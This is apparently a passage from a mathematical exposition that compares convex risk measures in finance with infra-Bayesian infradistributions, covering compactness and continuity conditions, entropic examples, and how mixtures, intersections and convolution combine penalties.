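The pairs with mass less than ε at ∞ are therefore dense in the set, for every ε. The set is complete in a suitable metric, so by Baire's theorem, countably many dense open subsets have a dense intersection. Taking ε = 1, 1/2, 1/3, … shows that the pairs with no mass at ∞ are dense, and they represent h on the payoffs that have a limit. For a general Polish space, K can have many additional points, but countably many compact sets cover them, and the argument works for each of these sets. Every bounded continuous payoff on X is the limit of a decreasing sequence of payoffs that extend to K, so the representation holds for all bounded continuous payoffs by continuity from above.

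If h has a finite value for every continuous payoff, including unbounded ones, Delbaen needs no continuity assumption. An increasing concave functional with this property is automatically continuous from above, and all the measures in its representation are supported on one compact set. To see why the compact set exists on the natural numbers, suppose that the measures together gave positive mass to infinitely many states. One could then choose a single payoff whose losses in those states grow fast enough to make its value −∞. The lower limit does not meet the finiteness assumption, since the payoff f(n) = −n has the lower limit −∞.

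## Do the compactness conditions match?

Continuity from above guarantees that countably additive measures represent h, but a payoff may still have no worst case among them. Measures whose totals approach the infimum may concentrate on ever smaller events or move to ever more distant states, and so have no limit in the set. Both theories prevent this with a compactness condition. Risk theory places its condition on the penalty's level sets, each of which contains all measures whose penalty is at most some number c, and infra-Bayesianism places its condition on the measures in the set H. Kosoy and Appel's condition of December 2020 is stricter than the one in risk theory. Appel later adopted the same condition as risk theory, applied to continuous payoffs.

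### The Lebesgue property

Fix a reference measure P again, and let h be a cash-additive, increasing and concave functional with the Fatou property, h(0) = 0 and minimal penalty α. Jouini, Schachermayer and Touzi, in *Law Invariant Risk Measures have the Fatou Property*, say that h has the Lebesgue property if h(fₙ) converges to h(f) whenever payoffs fₙ with a common bound converge to f with P-probability 1. The Fatou property gives only one of the two inequalities that this requires. An ordinary expectation has the Lebesgue property by the dominated convergence theorem. If the space of P-integrable functions is separable, the following are equivalent:

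- h has the Lebesgue property.
- h is continuous from below.
- Every finitely additive measure with a finite penalty is countably additive.
- Every level set of α is weakly compact.
- For every payoff f, some measure Q attains the minimum of E_Q[f] + α(Q).

Weak convergence here means that expectations converge for every bounded measurable payoff, including discontinuous ones. By the Dunford–Pettis theorem, a closed level set is compact in this sense exactly when it is uniformly integrable, meaning that for every ε > 0 there is a δ > 0 such that every event with P-probability below δ has probability below ε under every measure in the set.

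Continuity from below is a special case of the Lebesgue property. To prove the converse, we repeat the argument that derived the Fatou property from continuity from above, but replace the supremum of fₙ and all later payoffs with their infimum. This gives lim inf h(fₙ) ≥ h(f), and the Fatou property gives lim sup h(fₙ) ≤ h(f).

To get from the Lebesgue property to compactness, suppose that the level set for some c > 0 is not uniformly integrable. Then there are a number a > 0, measures Qₙ with penalty at most c, and events Aₙ such that Qₙ(Aₙ) ≥ a for every n, although the payoffs that pay 1 on Aₙ converge to 0 with P-probability 1. Let fₙ lose 2c/a on Aₙ and nothing elsewhere. Then

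h(fₙ) ≤ E_Qₙ[fₙ] + α(Qₙ) ≤ −2c + c = −c,

while fₙ converges to the zero payoff, whose value is 0. This contradicts the Lebesgue property. The argument depends on being able to scale up the loss until it outweighs the penalty.

Compactness in turn ensures that some measure attains the worst case. If f lies between −r and r, then h(f) ≤ r, and any measure with a penalty above 2r gives a total above r. We can therefore restrict attention to the level set of measures with penalty at most 2r. This set is compact and E_Q[f] + α(Q) is lower semicontinuous, so it has a minimum there. The Lebesgue property also follows from restricting to this level set. By Egorov's theorem, fₙ converges to f uniformly outside an event of arbitrarily small P-probability, and uniform integrability makes the probability of this event uniformly small under all Q in the level set.

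For the third condition, the finitely additive measures with penalty at most c always form a compact set, and the Fatou property makes the countably additive ones dense in it. The countably additive ones therefore form a compact set only if every finitely additive measure with penalty at most c is countably additive.

The essential infimum on the interval from 0 to 1 fails all five conditions. Its penalty is 0 for every permitted measure, including the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1/n, which puts all its mass on an event of P-probability 1/n. Average Value at Risk at the 5% level satisfies all five, because no permitted Q makes an event more than 20 times as likely as it is under P.

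For penalties of the form E_P[g(dQ/dP)], Föllmer and colleagues give a simple sufficient condition, that g(z)/z tends to infinity as z grows. Relative entropy, with g(z) = z log z, meets this condition, but g(z) = |z − 1| does not, and its penalty never exceeds 2. Under this second penalty, a payoff that loses 10 on an event of probability p and nothing elsewhere has the value −8 − 2p, because the worst case puts all probability on the event. As p tends to 0, the value tends to −8 instead of 0.

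Jouini and colleagues also describe the law-invariant case, in which h(f) depends only on the distribution of f under P. If P has no atoms, the Fatou property is then automatic, and h is a penalized worst case over mixtures of Average Value at Risk at different levels. The Lebesgue property can still fail, as it does for the essential infimum. It holds exactly when, for each bound on the penalty, the mixtures within that bound put uniformly little weight on levels near 0, where Average Value at Risk approaches the essential infimum.

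### From attainment back to compactness

The remaining implication, from attainment to compactness, is the difficult one. It rests on a theorem of Robert James, which says that a closed, bounded, convex set in a Banach space is weakly compact if every continuous linear functional attains its minimum on it. The theorem applies directly to a coherent risk measure, because all level sets of the penalty function equal the set of measures with penalty 0, and the continuous linear functionals on integrable densities are exactly the bounded payoffs. Delbaen proved the coherent case this way.

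With a general penalty, the measure that minimizes E_Q[f] + α(Q) need not minimize E_Q[f] over any level set chosen in advance. Jouini and colleagues therefore use a variant of James's theorem whose proof Orihuela gave them. The proof adds the penalty as an extra coordinate and works with the epigraph of α, the set of pairs (Q, b) with b ≥ α(Q), which has the same form as the infra-Bayesian set H. If E_Q[f] + α(Q) attains its minimum for every payoff f, then E_Q[f] + tb attains its minimum over these pairs for every f and every t > 0. The epigraph is unbounded, but pairs with b above a certain bound cannot be minimizers, so the proof can discard them and apply an inequality of Simons that underlies James's theorem. The proof needs the separability assumption, which Delbaen later removed.

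The theorem also extends to unbounded payoffs. Ruiz Galán and Orihuela (2013), in *Lebesgue property for convex risk measures on Orlicz spaces*, treat payoffs that satisfy a moment condition instead of a bound. Owari (2013), in *On the Lebesgue Property of Monotone Convex Functions*, notes that Ruiz Galán and Orihuela had to assume a stronger form of semicontinuity, which excludes even some ordinary expectations. Owari proves the equivalence for a much wider class of payoff spaces under the weaker assumption that h has a countably additive representation. Compactness of a level set then means that for every payoff f in the space, the products of f and the densities in the level set are uniformly integrable.

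Owari does not assume cash additivity either, so the measures may have any mass. Cash additivity had kept the level sets bounded, which the earlier proofs needed. A theorem by Orihuela and Ruiz Galán replaces it with coercivity, meaning that the constant grows faster than the mass. This holds whenever h is finite on all bounded payoffs. A pair with mass λ and constant b values a sure loss of t at b − λt, which must be at least h(−t), so

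b ≥ tλ + h(−t) for every t > 0.

Any bound on b therefore bounds λ. For example, the masses of the expected exponential utility E_P[1 − exp(−f)] from the discussion of Lipschitz conditions have no common bound, so it is not an infradistribution. But every pair with a constant of at most 1 has a mass of at most e ≈ 2.72. Owari's *Maximum Lebesgue Extension of Monotone Convex Functions* (2013) uses the same coercive theorem and needs only the Fatou property because it computes the penalty from bounded payoffs.

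### Tightness for continuous payoffs

Without a reference measure, there is no fixed P with which to define uniform integrability. The natural substitute is tightness: for every ε > 0, one compact set carries all but ε of the mass of every measure in the family. Föllmer and Schied give a condition on h that implies it. As Föllmer and Knispel report, they call a convex risk measure on bounded measurable payoffs tight if there are compact sets K₁ ⊆ K₂ ⊆ … such that

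h(t on Kₙ, 0 elsewhere) → t for every t ≥ 1.

The limit t is the value of receiving t for certain, so what happens far away must eventually stop affecting the value. For continuous payoffs, such an h can be represented by countably additive measures, and the minimum in the representation is attained. On a Polish space, the level sets of the penalty then have compact closures.

A short calculation shows why the condition involves every t. If Q has penalty at most c, the value of the payoff on the left is at most tQ(Kₙ) + c. Rearranging gives

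Q(outside Kₙ) ≤ c/t + (t − h(t on Kₙ, 0 elsewhere))/t.

We can make the right side small by first choosing t large compared with c, and then n large enough for that t. With t = 1 alone, the bound would give no information about measures with a penalty above 1.

Attainment for every bounded continuous payoff also implies tight level sets. Suppose a level set is not tight. Then there are an ε > 0, measures Q₁, Q₂, … in the level set, and compact sets K₁, K₂, … at least a fixed distance apart, with Qₙ(Kₙ) ≥ ε for every n. Let φₙ be a continuous bump that equals 1 on Kₙ and vanishes a short distance away, and consider only payoffs of the form a₁φ₁ + a₂φ₂ + … with bounded coefficients. On these payoffs, a measure Q acts as the summable sequence of numbers E_Q[φₙ]. By the coercive version of James's theorem, the sequences from the level set have uniformly small tails. This is a contradiction, because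 the nth term of the sequence for Qₙ is at least ε.

### The condition of December 2020

When Kosoy and Appel moved from compact to Polish spaces, they required that the measures in H, without their constants, all lie in one compact set. On the functional side, this corresponds to the Lipschitz condition together with compact almost-support. In its first form, compact almost-support means that for every ε > 0 there is a compact set C such that

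|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε · sup|f − g| whenever f and g agree on C.

By Prokhorov's theorem, a family of non-negative measures on a Polish space is relatively compact exactly when its masses are bounded and it is tight. The Lipschitz condition bounds the masses, so almost-support must imply tightness. The converse is immediate, because if every measure in H has mass at most ε outside a compact set C, changing a payoff outside C changes its value under each pair by at most ε times the size of the change.

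For the other direction, suppose that some pair (m, b) has mass above ε outside C. Then m also gives mass above ε to some compact set K that does not meet C. A continuous payoff that is 0 on C, −t on K, and between −t and 0 elsewhere has a value of at most b − t·m(K) under the pair, but almost-support and h(0) = 0 require a value of at least −εt. These bounds contradict each other for large enough t, however large b is, so a measure with an enormous penalty has to satisfy the same tightness bound as one with no penalty.

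The financial theorem treats each level set separately. For example, the compact set in Föllmer and Schied's tightness argument may grow with the penalty c.

### The entropic functional on the natural numbers

The entropic functional shows the difference. Let the states be the natural numbers 1, 2, 3, …, with reference probabilities P(k) = 2⁻ᵏ, and set

h(f) = −log E_P[exp(−f)].

The minimal penalty is relative entropy, as in the two-state case. For the point mass at state k it equals log(1/P(k)) = k log 2. This is finite, so every point mass belongs to a pair in H. Compact sets of natural numbers are finite, so for any compact set some point mass lies outside it, and the December 2020 condition fails.

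To see this in the values, take the first n states as the compact set and lower the zero payoff by t in all other states. Since the other states have total probability 2⁻ⁿ, the value falls by

log(1 + 2⁻ⁿ(eᵗ − 1)).

| Loss t in the other states | Fall in value, n = 10 | Fall in value, n = 20 | Fall in value, n = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 10 | 3.11 | 0.021 | below 0.001 |
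| 100 | 93.07 | 86.14 | 0.019 |

When n = 10, the other states have a combined probability of less than one in a thousand, but a loss of 100 in them still lowers the value by about 93. In general, a loss of t in these states lowers the value by at least t − n log 2. For any fixed n, the ratio of the fall to the loss approaches 1 as t grows, so no compact set works for any ε below 1.

However, the level sets are tight. If H(Q|P) ≤ c, then

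Q(outside the first n states) ≤ (c + log 2)/(n log 2).

For c = 10 log 2, the smallest c whose level set contains the point mass at state 10, this bound is 11/n. Every measure in that level set therefore has at most 1% of its mass beyond state 1,100. The functional has the Lebesgue property, and every bounded payoff has a worst case.

The first definition excluded the entropic functional not just on the natural numbers but for every reference measure P under which no compact set has probability 1, including the normal distribution on the real line. Conditioning P on an event A gives a measure with relative entropy log(1/P(A)), which is finite whenever P(A) is positive. For these P, there are infinitely many events of positive probability that are at least a fixed distance apart, and the measures conditioned on them are not tight.

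### The later condition

Appel's later definition allows the compact set to depend on the size of the payoffs. For every ε > 0 and every r > 0, there must be a compact set C such that

|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ ε whenever f and g agree on C and both lie between −r and r.

In the entropic example, if f and g agree on the first n states, the functional's values at f and g differ by at most log(1 + 2⁻ⁿ(e²ʳ − 1)). This bound tends to 0 as n grows, so the functional qualifies. For a given ε, each additional unit of r requires about three more states. Appel said that in 2020 the dependence on r would have looked like an unmotivated hack.

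The new condition has several equivalent forms. Call h representable if it is an infimum over affine measures. Appel's theorem states that for an increasing, concave and 1-Lipschitz functional on bounded continuous payoffs with h(0) ≥ 0, the following are equivalent:

1. h has compact almost-support in the later sense.
2. h is representable and continuous from below.
3. h is continuous in the strict topology.
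4. h is representable and continuous along strictly convergent sequences.
5. h is representable, and for every b\*, the minimal points with b ≤ b\* form a relatively compact set.

Appel's second condition uses the term "Scott-continuous" instead of "continuous from below". The two are equivalent when suprema are pointwise, by the same argument that identified Antiscott-continuity with continuity from above.

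For a convex risk measure, the minimal points with b ≤ b\* are the pairs (Q, α(Q)) with α(Q) ≤ b\*. The fifth condition therefore requires the level sets of the penalty to be tight.

The first condition implies the third. Suppose g differs from f by at most δ on C. Moving g towards f by at most δ in each state gives a continuous payoff that equals f on C. By the Lipschitz condition, this changes the value by at most δ. By almost-support, the value of the adjusted payoff differs from that of f by at most ε.

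If the constants of the minimal points are bounded, the fifth condition with a large enough b\* covers all minimal points, and the first and later definitions of infradistributions coincide. The constants are bounded for crisp and homogeneous infradistributions, where b = 0, for cohomogeneous ones, where b = 1 − λ, and for every infradistribution obtained by updating a crisp one with bounded rewards off the event. The 2020 condition was therefore adequate for hypotheses that are sets of probability measures and for their updates, and was too strict only for penalties without an upper bound.

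### Is representability a separate assumption?

Representability is redundant in the second condition. Because of concavity, continuity from below implies continuity from above, which gives a representation. A scaling argument shows directly what happens to the measures.

Let h be cash-additive. By the Hahn–Banach theorem, finitely additive measures always represent it. Take any such Q with a finite penalty, and let continuous payoffs gₙ decrease pointwise to 0. For every t > 0, the definition of the penalty gives h(−tgₙ) ≤ −tE_Q[gₙ] + α(Q), so

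E_Q[gₙ] ≤ (α(Q) − h(−tgₙ))/t.

The payoffs −tgₙ increase to 0, so h(−tgₙ) tends to 0 by continuity from below, and the limit of E_Q[gₙ] is at most α(Q)/t. Since t was arbitrary, the limit is 0. By the Daniell–Stone theorem, every measure with a finite penalty is therefore countably additive. This is the third condition of Jouini and colleagues, stated without a reference measure. The argument works for measures of any mass if one replaces α(Q) with b and subtracts h(0) where needed.

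The fourth condition doesn't need representability either, because bounded increasing sequences with a continuous limit converge strictly. The fifth does need it, because the set of affine measures for the lower limit on the natural numbers is empty and therefore compact.

By Nendel's results on the strict topology, the second and third conditions are equivalent even without a Lipschitz condition. Nendel also explains why it is enough to test payoffs of bounded size. Unless the space is compact, every strict neighborhood of the zero payoff contains arbitrarily large payoffs, since they may be large far away. Continuity on the payoffs between −r and r, for each r separately, therefore looks weaker than strict continuity. For linear functionals the two are known to be equivalent, and Nendel extends this to increasing concave functionals. The resulting estimate is

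|h(f) − h(g)| ≤ M · sup over C of |f − g| + ε

for all f and g between −r and r, where both the compact set C and the number M may depend on r and ε. If f and g agree on C, this is the later almost-support condition. For a cash-additive h, one can take M = 1. For expected exponential utility, M = eʳ is enough, although no single Lipschitz constant works for all payoffs.

Nendel's theorem also covers families of functionals. In the sign convention for convex functionals, if there is a common bound on how much a sure gain raises their values, then one compact set C and one number M work for the entire family exactly when its values converge uniformly along sequences of payoffs that decrease to 0. Similarly, Appel shows that a set of infradistributions with bounded values h(0) is compact exactly when it is closed and its members share their compact almost-supports. For ordinary probability measures,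 Appel's result is Prokhorov's theorem.

### One theorem for two spaces of payoffs

The financial and infra-Bayesian equivalences both come from a theorem that Jean-Jacques Moreau published in 1964, which Owari cites. The theorem applies to a space of payoffs paired with a space of measures, and to a finite concave functional on the payoffs that is represented by those measures. The level sets of the functional's constant term are compact in the weak topology defined by the payoffs exactly when the functional is continuous in the Mackey topology, which is the finest locally convex topology on the payoffs whose continuous linear functionals are the given measures.

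If the payoffs are bounded random variables under P and the measures have integrable densities, Moreau's theorem connects weakly compact level sets with continuity in the corresponding Mackey topology. For these functionals, that continuity is equivalent to the Lebesgue property. If the payoffs are bounded continuous functions on a Polish space and the measures are countably additive, the Mackey topology is the strict topology. The theorem then shows that Appel's third and fifth conditions are equivalent, without requiring a Lipschitz condition.

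On the natural numbers with P(k) = 2⁻ᵏ, the two settings are identical. Every payoff is continuous, and since every state has positive probability, payoffs that agree with P-probability 1 are equal. Uniform integrability is then the same as tightness, because the events of small P-probability are those that contain none of the first n states, for some large n.

On other spaces, the continuous payoffs are a smaller class, and compactness is easier to achieve. The essential infimum on the interval from 0 to 1 fails the Lebesgue property, but for a continuous payoff it equals the payoff's lowest value. The interval is compact, so every family of probability measures on it is tight, and for every continuous payoff some point mass attains the worst case. A risk measure can therefore satisfy the infra-Bayesian condition and violate the financial one if the two theories apply it to different payoffs.

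### What breaks for payoffs between 0 and 1

Several of these arguments multiply a loss by an arbitrarily large t, which is impossible if payoffs must lie between 0 and 1. Appel notes that the second and third conditions remain equivalent on this domain, while some of the other equivalences fail. The fourth condition is also still equivalent to these two, since strict continuity implies continuity along sequences, which implies continuity from below. The first and fifth conditions are no longer equivalent to these three or to each other.

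Consider the following functional on the natural numbers:

h(f) = min { f(1), inf over k ≥ 2 of [ f(1)/2 + f(k)/2 + 1/2 − 1/(2k) ] }.

The kth term can be smaller than f(1) only if f(k) is below 1/k, and then by at most 1/(2k). Changing a payoff outside the first n states therefore changes its value by less than 1/(2n), so h has compact almost-support. But each k contributes a minimal point with a constant below 1/2 and a measure that puts mass 1/2 on state k. These measures are not tight, so the fifth condition fails. On the larger domain, a payoff of −1,000 at a single distant state would lower the value by hundreds, so the first condition would fail too.

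The fifth condition still implies the first. On the restricted domain, the constants of minimal points cannot exceed 1, so the fifth condition makes the minimal points uniformly tight. The first still implies the third, because the adjusted payoffs in that proof stay between 0 and 1.

Strict continuity, however, no longer guarantees almost-support. Let the space consist of the interval from 0 to 1 and, separately, the natural numbers. Let μ be the uniform distribution on the interval, and let μₖ be the uniform distribution on the points 1/k, 2/k, …, 1. Define

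h(f) = min { E_μ[f], inf over k of [ (3/4)E_μₖ[f] + f(k)/4 + 1/4 ] },

where f(k) is the payoff at the natural number k. For any fixed payoff, E_μₖ[f] tends to E_μ[f] as k grows. If E_μ[f] is below 1, the terms with large k then exceed it by a fixed margin, so only finitely many terms matter near f. If E_μ[f] = 1, payoffs within δ of f on the interval have values between 1 − δ and 1. So h is strictly continuous.

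But no compact set is an almost-support. Let f be sin²(πks) at each point s of the interval, 1 at every natural number except k, and either 0 or 1 at k. This payoff has average 1/2 on the interval, but it is 0 at all the points that μₖ uses. Its value is 1/4 if f(k) = 0 and 1/2 if f(k) = 1. A compact set contains only finitely many natural numbers, so some k lies outside it, and changing the payoff only at k changes the value by 1/4. For each payoff, only finitely many natural numbers matter, but which ones matter depends on the payoff. On the full domain, concavity and unlimited losses exclude this behavior.

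## What do operations on infradistributions do to the penalties?

An infra-Bayesian agent builds complicated hypotheses out of simple ones, for example by averaging them or by allowing any of them to be true. Let payoffs again range over all continuous functions on a compact space. A cash-additive infradistribution is the epigraph of its minimal penalty, so any operation that preserves cash additivity is also an operation on penalties. Kosoy and Appel show that mixtures, pushforwards, pointwise minimums and intersections preserve it, but updating does not always do so.

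### Mixtures and pushforwards

Suppose an agent has a prior with weights ζ₁, ζ₂, … over hypotheses with functionals h₁, h₂, … and penalties α₁, α₂, …. The mixture has the functional h(f) = Σ ζᵢhᵢ(f). Each hypothesis has its own worst case, and the choice of one measure does not restrict the others, so we can take all the infima together:

h(f) = inf over μ₁, μ₂, … of { Σ ζᵢE_μᵢ[f] + Σ ζᵢαᵢ(μᵢ) }.

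The first sum is the expectation of f under the measure μ = Σ ζᵢμᵢ. Many choices of components can produce the same μ, and only the cheapest of them matters. The penalty of the mixture is therefore

α(μ) = inf { Σ ζᵢαᵢ(μᵢ) : Σ ζᵢμᵢ = μ }.

Righi (2018), in *A theory for combinations of risk measures*, proves this formula for arbitrary families of convex risk measures with the Fatou property, and notes that the formula gives the minimal penalty exactly when its result is lower semicontinuous. The result is always lower semicontinuous for countably many hypotheses on a compact space.

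If every hypothesis is a single probability measure with penalty 0, the mixture is their weighted average, as in ordinary Bayesian reasoning. If some hypotheses allow more than one measure, some of that uncertainty remains in the mixture. For example, the lowest payoff has penalty 0 at every probability measure. A mixture that gives weight 0.9 to the expectation under P and weight 0.1 to the lowest payoff therefore has penalty 0 at every measure of the form 0.9P + 0.1ν, where ν is any probability measure, and infinite penalty elsewhere.

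A pushforward translates a hypothesis about one set of states into a hypothesis about another. Let g be a continuous map from X to Y. The value of a payoff f on Y is h(f∘g), the value of the payoff that gives f(g(x)) in state x. Since the expectation of f∘g under μ equals the expectation of f under the image of μ, we can again group the measures, this time by their images:

α_Y(ν) = inf { α(μ) : g maps μ to ν }.

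A measure ν that is not the image of any measure on X has an infinite penalty.

Suppose we push forward the entropic functional for a fair die along a map g that records only whether the die shows a six. The penalty of a model in which a six has probability 1/2 is the smallest relative entropy, with respect to the fair die, among distributions over the six faces with that property. The minimizing distribution gives each of the other faces probability 0.1, and its relative entropy is 0.294. Putting the remaining probability on a single face instead would give 1.099. Whatever the probability of a six, the minimizing distribution keeps the other faces equally likely, so the pushforward is the entropic functional whose reference measure gives a six probability 1/6.

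### The pointwise minimum

An agent may know that one of two hypotheses holds without having probabilities for them. Its functional is then h(f) = min { h₁(f), h₂(f) }, and its set of affine measures is the union of the two sets, completed as usual. As with a firm that answers to several supervisors, the smaller of the two penalties represents h, but it is often not convex, and then it is not minimal. The minimal penalty is its closed convex hull, the largest convex and lower semicontinuous function that never exceeds it:

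α(μ) = min { tα₁(μ₁) + (1 − t)α₂(μ₂) : tμ₁ + (1 − t)μ₂ = μ, 0 ≤ t ≤ 1 }.

This is the mixture formula with the worst case now taken over the weights as well, because the smaller of two numbers is also the smallest of their weighted averages.

For an example with two states, let μ₁ give the bad state probability 0.3 and carry no penalty, and let μ₂ give it probability 0.7 and carry a penalty of 0.1. For a payoff of x in the bad state and y in the good one,

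h(x, y) = min { 0.3x + 0.7y, 0.7x + 0.3y + 0.1 }.

The midpoint of μ₁ and μ₂ gives each state probability 1/2. It appears in neither of the original pairs, so the minimum of the two penalties is infinite there, but the convex hull gives it the penalty ½ · 0 + ½ · 0.1 = 0.05. This is the smallest penalty that leaves the value of every payoff unchanged. A payoff of 0 in the bad state and 0.25 in the good one has the value 0.175 under both pairs and an expectation of 0.125 under the midpoint, so a penalty below 0.05 would lower its value. A penalty of 0.05 never lowers a payoff's value, because the value under an equal mixture of two pairs is the average of their values, which is at least the smaller of the two.

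An equal mixture of the same two pairs would keep only their midpoint, which has a constant of 0.05. The mixture would value a payoff of 0 in the bad state and 1 in the good state at 0.55, whereas the minimum is 0.4 because μ₂ alone can determine it.

Righi obtains the convex hull for coherent risk measures, but for convex ones he equates the infimum of the mixture penalties with the plain minimum of the original penalties. His proof assumes that a mixture's penalty at μ is never below all the original penalties at μ. This fails at the midpoint, where the mixture's penalty is finite but both original penalties are infinite. The plain minimum still gives the correct values of h, so the error affects only which penalty is identified as the minimal one.

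With infinitely many hypotheses, the closure also matters. If the hypotheses are the point masses at 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, each with penalty 0, the hull also gives penalty 0 to their limit, the point mass at 0.

### Intersection

If both hypotheses hold, the agent can keep only the pairs that belong to both sets. A pair (μ, b) does so when b ≥ α₁(μ) and b ≥ α₂(μ), so the penalty of the intersection is

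α(μ) = max { α₁(μ), α₂(μ) }.

The intersection's penalty is the pointwise maximum of the two original penalties. It is already minimal, because the maximum of two convex, lower semicontinuous functions is also convex and lower semicontinuous. For example, if one crisp hypothesis puts the probability of rain between 0.2 and 0.5 and another puts it between 0.4 and 0.7, their intersection puts it between 0.4 and 0.5.

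The functional is less simple than the set. Taking the larger of h₁(f) and h₂(f) may destroy concavity, so Kosoy and Appel define

h(f) = sup { ph₁(f₁) + (1 − p)h₂(f₂) : pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂ ≤ f, 0 ≤ p ≤ 1 }.

We recover the penalty by subtracting E_μ[f] and taking the supremum over f. For given f₁ and f₂, the best f is pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂, since a larger payoff can only raise the expectation we subtract. Taking the supremum over f₁ and f₂ then gives pα₁(μ) + (1 − p)α₂(μ), and the best choice of p gives the larger of α₁(μ) and α₂(μ).

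An intersection need not be an infradistribution. Normalization requires h(0) = 0, and h(0) is the smallest value of max { α₁, α₂ }. On a compact space this is 0 exactly when some measure has penalty 0 under both hypotheses, and h(1) = 1 then follows from cash additivity. The intersection of two entropic functionals with different reference measures is not an infradistribution, because each penalty is 0 only at its own reference measure. If the reference probabilities of the bad state are 0.3 and 0.7, the smallest value is 0.087, reached when the bad state has probability 0.5.

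Infinitely many hypotheses share a measure with penalty 0 if every finite selection of them does, because the measures with penalty 0 under each hypothesis form a compact set.

### Sharing risk adds the penalties

Finance has another way to combine two valuations of the same payoffs. Barrieu and El Karoui (2007), in *Pricing, Hedging and Optimally Designing Derivatives via Minimization of Risk Measures*, consider two agents who divide a risky position between them. One takes g, the other keeps f − g, and they choose g to make the sum of their valuations as large as possible:

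h(f) = sup over g of { h₁(f − g) + h₂(g) }.

For the risk measures ρ = −h, this minimizes the total risk, and the operation is called the inf-convolution. Its penalty follows by splitting E_μ[f] into E_μ[f − g] + E_μ[g]. Since f − g and g can be any two payoffs, the supremum of h(f) − E_μ[f] is

α(μ) = α₁(μ) + α₂(μ).

Barrieu and El Karoui show that the result is finite exactly when some measure has a finite penalty under both agents' valuations. This measure may be only finitely additive.

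*Extended Convolution Bounds on the Fréchet Problem* (2025) notes that for monetary risk measures, which are monotone and cash-additive, an allocation has the best total exactly when it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other allocation helps one agent without hurting another. This is because cash additivity lets the agents divide any increase in the total through side payments without changing the total.

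Convolution, like intersection, gives h(0) = 0 only if some measure has penalty 0 under both valuations. Otherwise, two agents who start with nothing can gain by betting against each other. Suppose both have entropic valuations, but one gives the bad state probability 0.3 and the other 0.7. They can bet 0.424 at even odds, each on the state they consider more likely. The bet is worth 0.087 to each, so h(0) = 0.174. If both maximized expected payoffs under these beliefs instead, they would keep raising the stakes, and h(0) would be infinite.

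The next table gives the penalties for the two entropic valuations, where q is the probability of the bad state under a given model. The mixture has equal weights.

| q | First penalty | Second penalty | Minimum | Mixture | Intersection | Convolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.087 | 0.087 | 0 | 0 | 0.087 | 0.174 |
| 0.7 | 0.339 | 0 | 0 | 0.097 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 0.9 | 0.794 | 0.116 | 0.116 | 0.425 | 0.794 | 0.910 |

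For any two penalty functions, the penalty of the minimum is at most that of the mixture, which is at most that of the convolution. The first inequality holds because the minimum's penalty is minimized over the weights, while the mixture's weights are fixed. The second holds because the mixture's penalty is at most the weighted average of the two penalties. That average is no more than the larger penalty, and so no more than their sum, which is the convolution's penalty.

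### Is there an infra-Bayesian counterpart?

Mixing a functional h with itself, taking the minimum of h and h, or intersecting its set with itself returns h, but convolving h with itself doubles the penalty and gives 2h(f/2). An entropic investor values an equal chance of 0 or 10 at 0.693, but two such investors who split this payoff equally value their shares at 1.373 in total. Barrieu and El Karoui treat the general case, in which an agent with risk tolerance γ has the valuation γh(f/γ) and the penalty γα. Two agents with tolerances γ₁ and γ₂ value a shared position as one agent with tolerance γ₁ + γ₂ would, and it is optimal for each to take a share in proportion to their tolerance.

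Therefore, no combination of mixtures, minimums and intersections can replace convolution. However, the formula for the intersection is a kind of risk sharing. *Inf-convolution and optimal risk sharing with countable sets of risk measures* (Righi and Moresco, 2020) studies a version with fixed weights. For two agents, this version, written in terms of h, is the supremum of ph₁(f₁) + (1 − p)h₂(f₂) over payoffs with pf₁ + (1 − p)f₂ = f, and its penalty is the weighted average pα₁(μ) + (1 − p)α₂(μ). Kosoy and Appel's formula also maximizes over p, so its penalty is the larger of α₁(μ) and α₂(μ).

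Their direct product does add penalties, but for two successive outcomes. It first values f(x, y) as a payoff in y for each fixed x, using h₂, and then applies h₁ to the resulting function of x. If a joint distribution gives x the distribution μ, and gives y the distribution μₓ once x is known, its penalty is

α₁(μ) + E_μ[α₂(μₓ)].

For entropic functionals, this is the chain rule for relative entropy, so the direct product of two entropic functionals is the entropic functional of the product of their reference measures. Convolution instead adds two penalties for the same distribution of the same outcome. None of the operations that Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020 adds penalties in this way.

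### Penalties that fit in a finite list

The agent that Aryal and colleagues built uses only some of these operations. It builds each finite list of extremal minimal points from a single affine measure, as a weighted mixture of existing lists, or as their union. Mixing a list of n points with a list of k points gives at most nk points, one for each pair, and taking their union gives at most n + k. The agent can then discard any point that is a mixture of others.

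If every stored point has mass 1, the list (μ₁, b₁), …, (μₙ, bₙ) represents the penalty

α(μ) = min { Σ tᵢbᵢ : Σ tᵢμᵢ = μ },

where the weights tᵢ are non-negative and sum to 1. The penalty is infinite at any μ that is not a mixture of the stored measures. Its graph consists of finitely many flat pieces, so it is piecewise linear. Conversely, a finite list of corners is enough for any convex penalty of this kind. On a finite state space, this includes Average Value at Risk, whose permitted measures form a polytope (a shape with finitely many corners and flat sides), and the penalty 10q − 5 from the example with a fair and a pessimistic model. If all the initial constants are 0, mixtures and unions keep them at 0, and positive constants enter only through updates.

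Relative entropy is strictly convex: its value at a mixture of two different measures is below the weighted average of its values at those measures. Every point on its graph is therefore extremal, as with the parabola in an earlier example, so an exact representation needs infinitely many points even with only two states. Finite lists stay finite under mixtures and unions, so the agent can never represent relative entropy exactly.

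It can come close, though. For a fair coin, the agent can store relative entropy at the five probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Straight lines between these points lie on or above the true curve, so the agent never undervalues a payoff, and it overvalues one by at most the largest gap between the lines and the curve. That gap is 0.100 with these five points and 0.048 with nine equally spaced points.

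Intersections also keep penalties piecewise linear, but they can create corners that neither list contains. On two states, let one penalty be q/2 and the other be 0 up to q = 1/2 and 2q − 1 beyond it. Their maximum has a corner at q = 2/3, where both equal 1/3. An agent that used intersections would have to compute such crossing points as well as combine the points it had stored.
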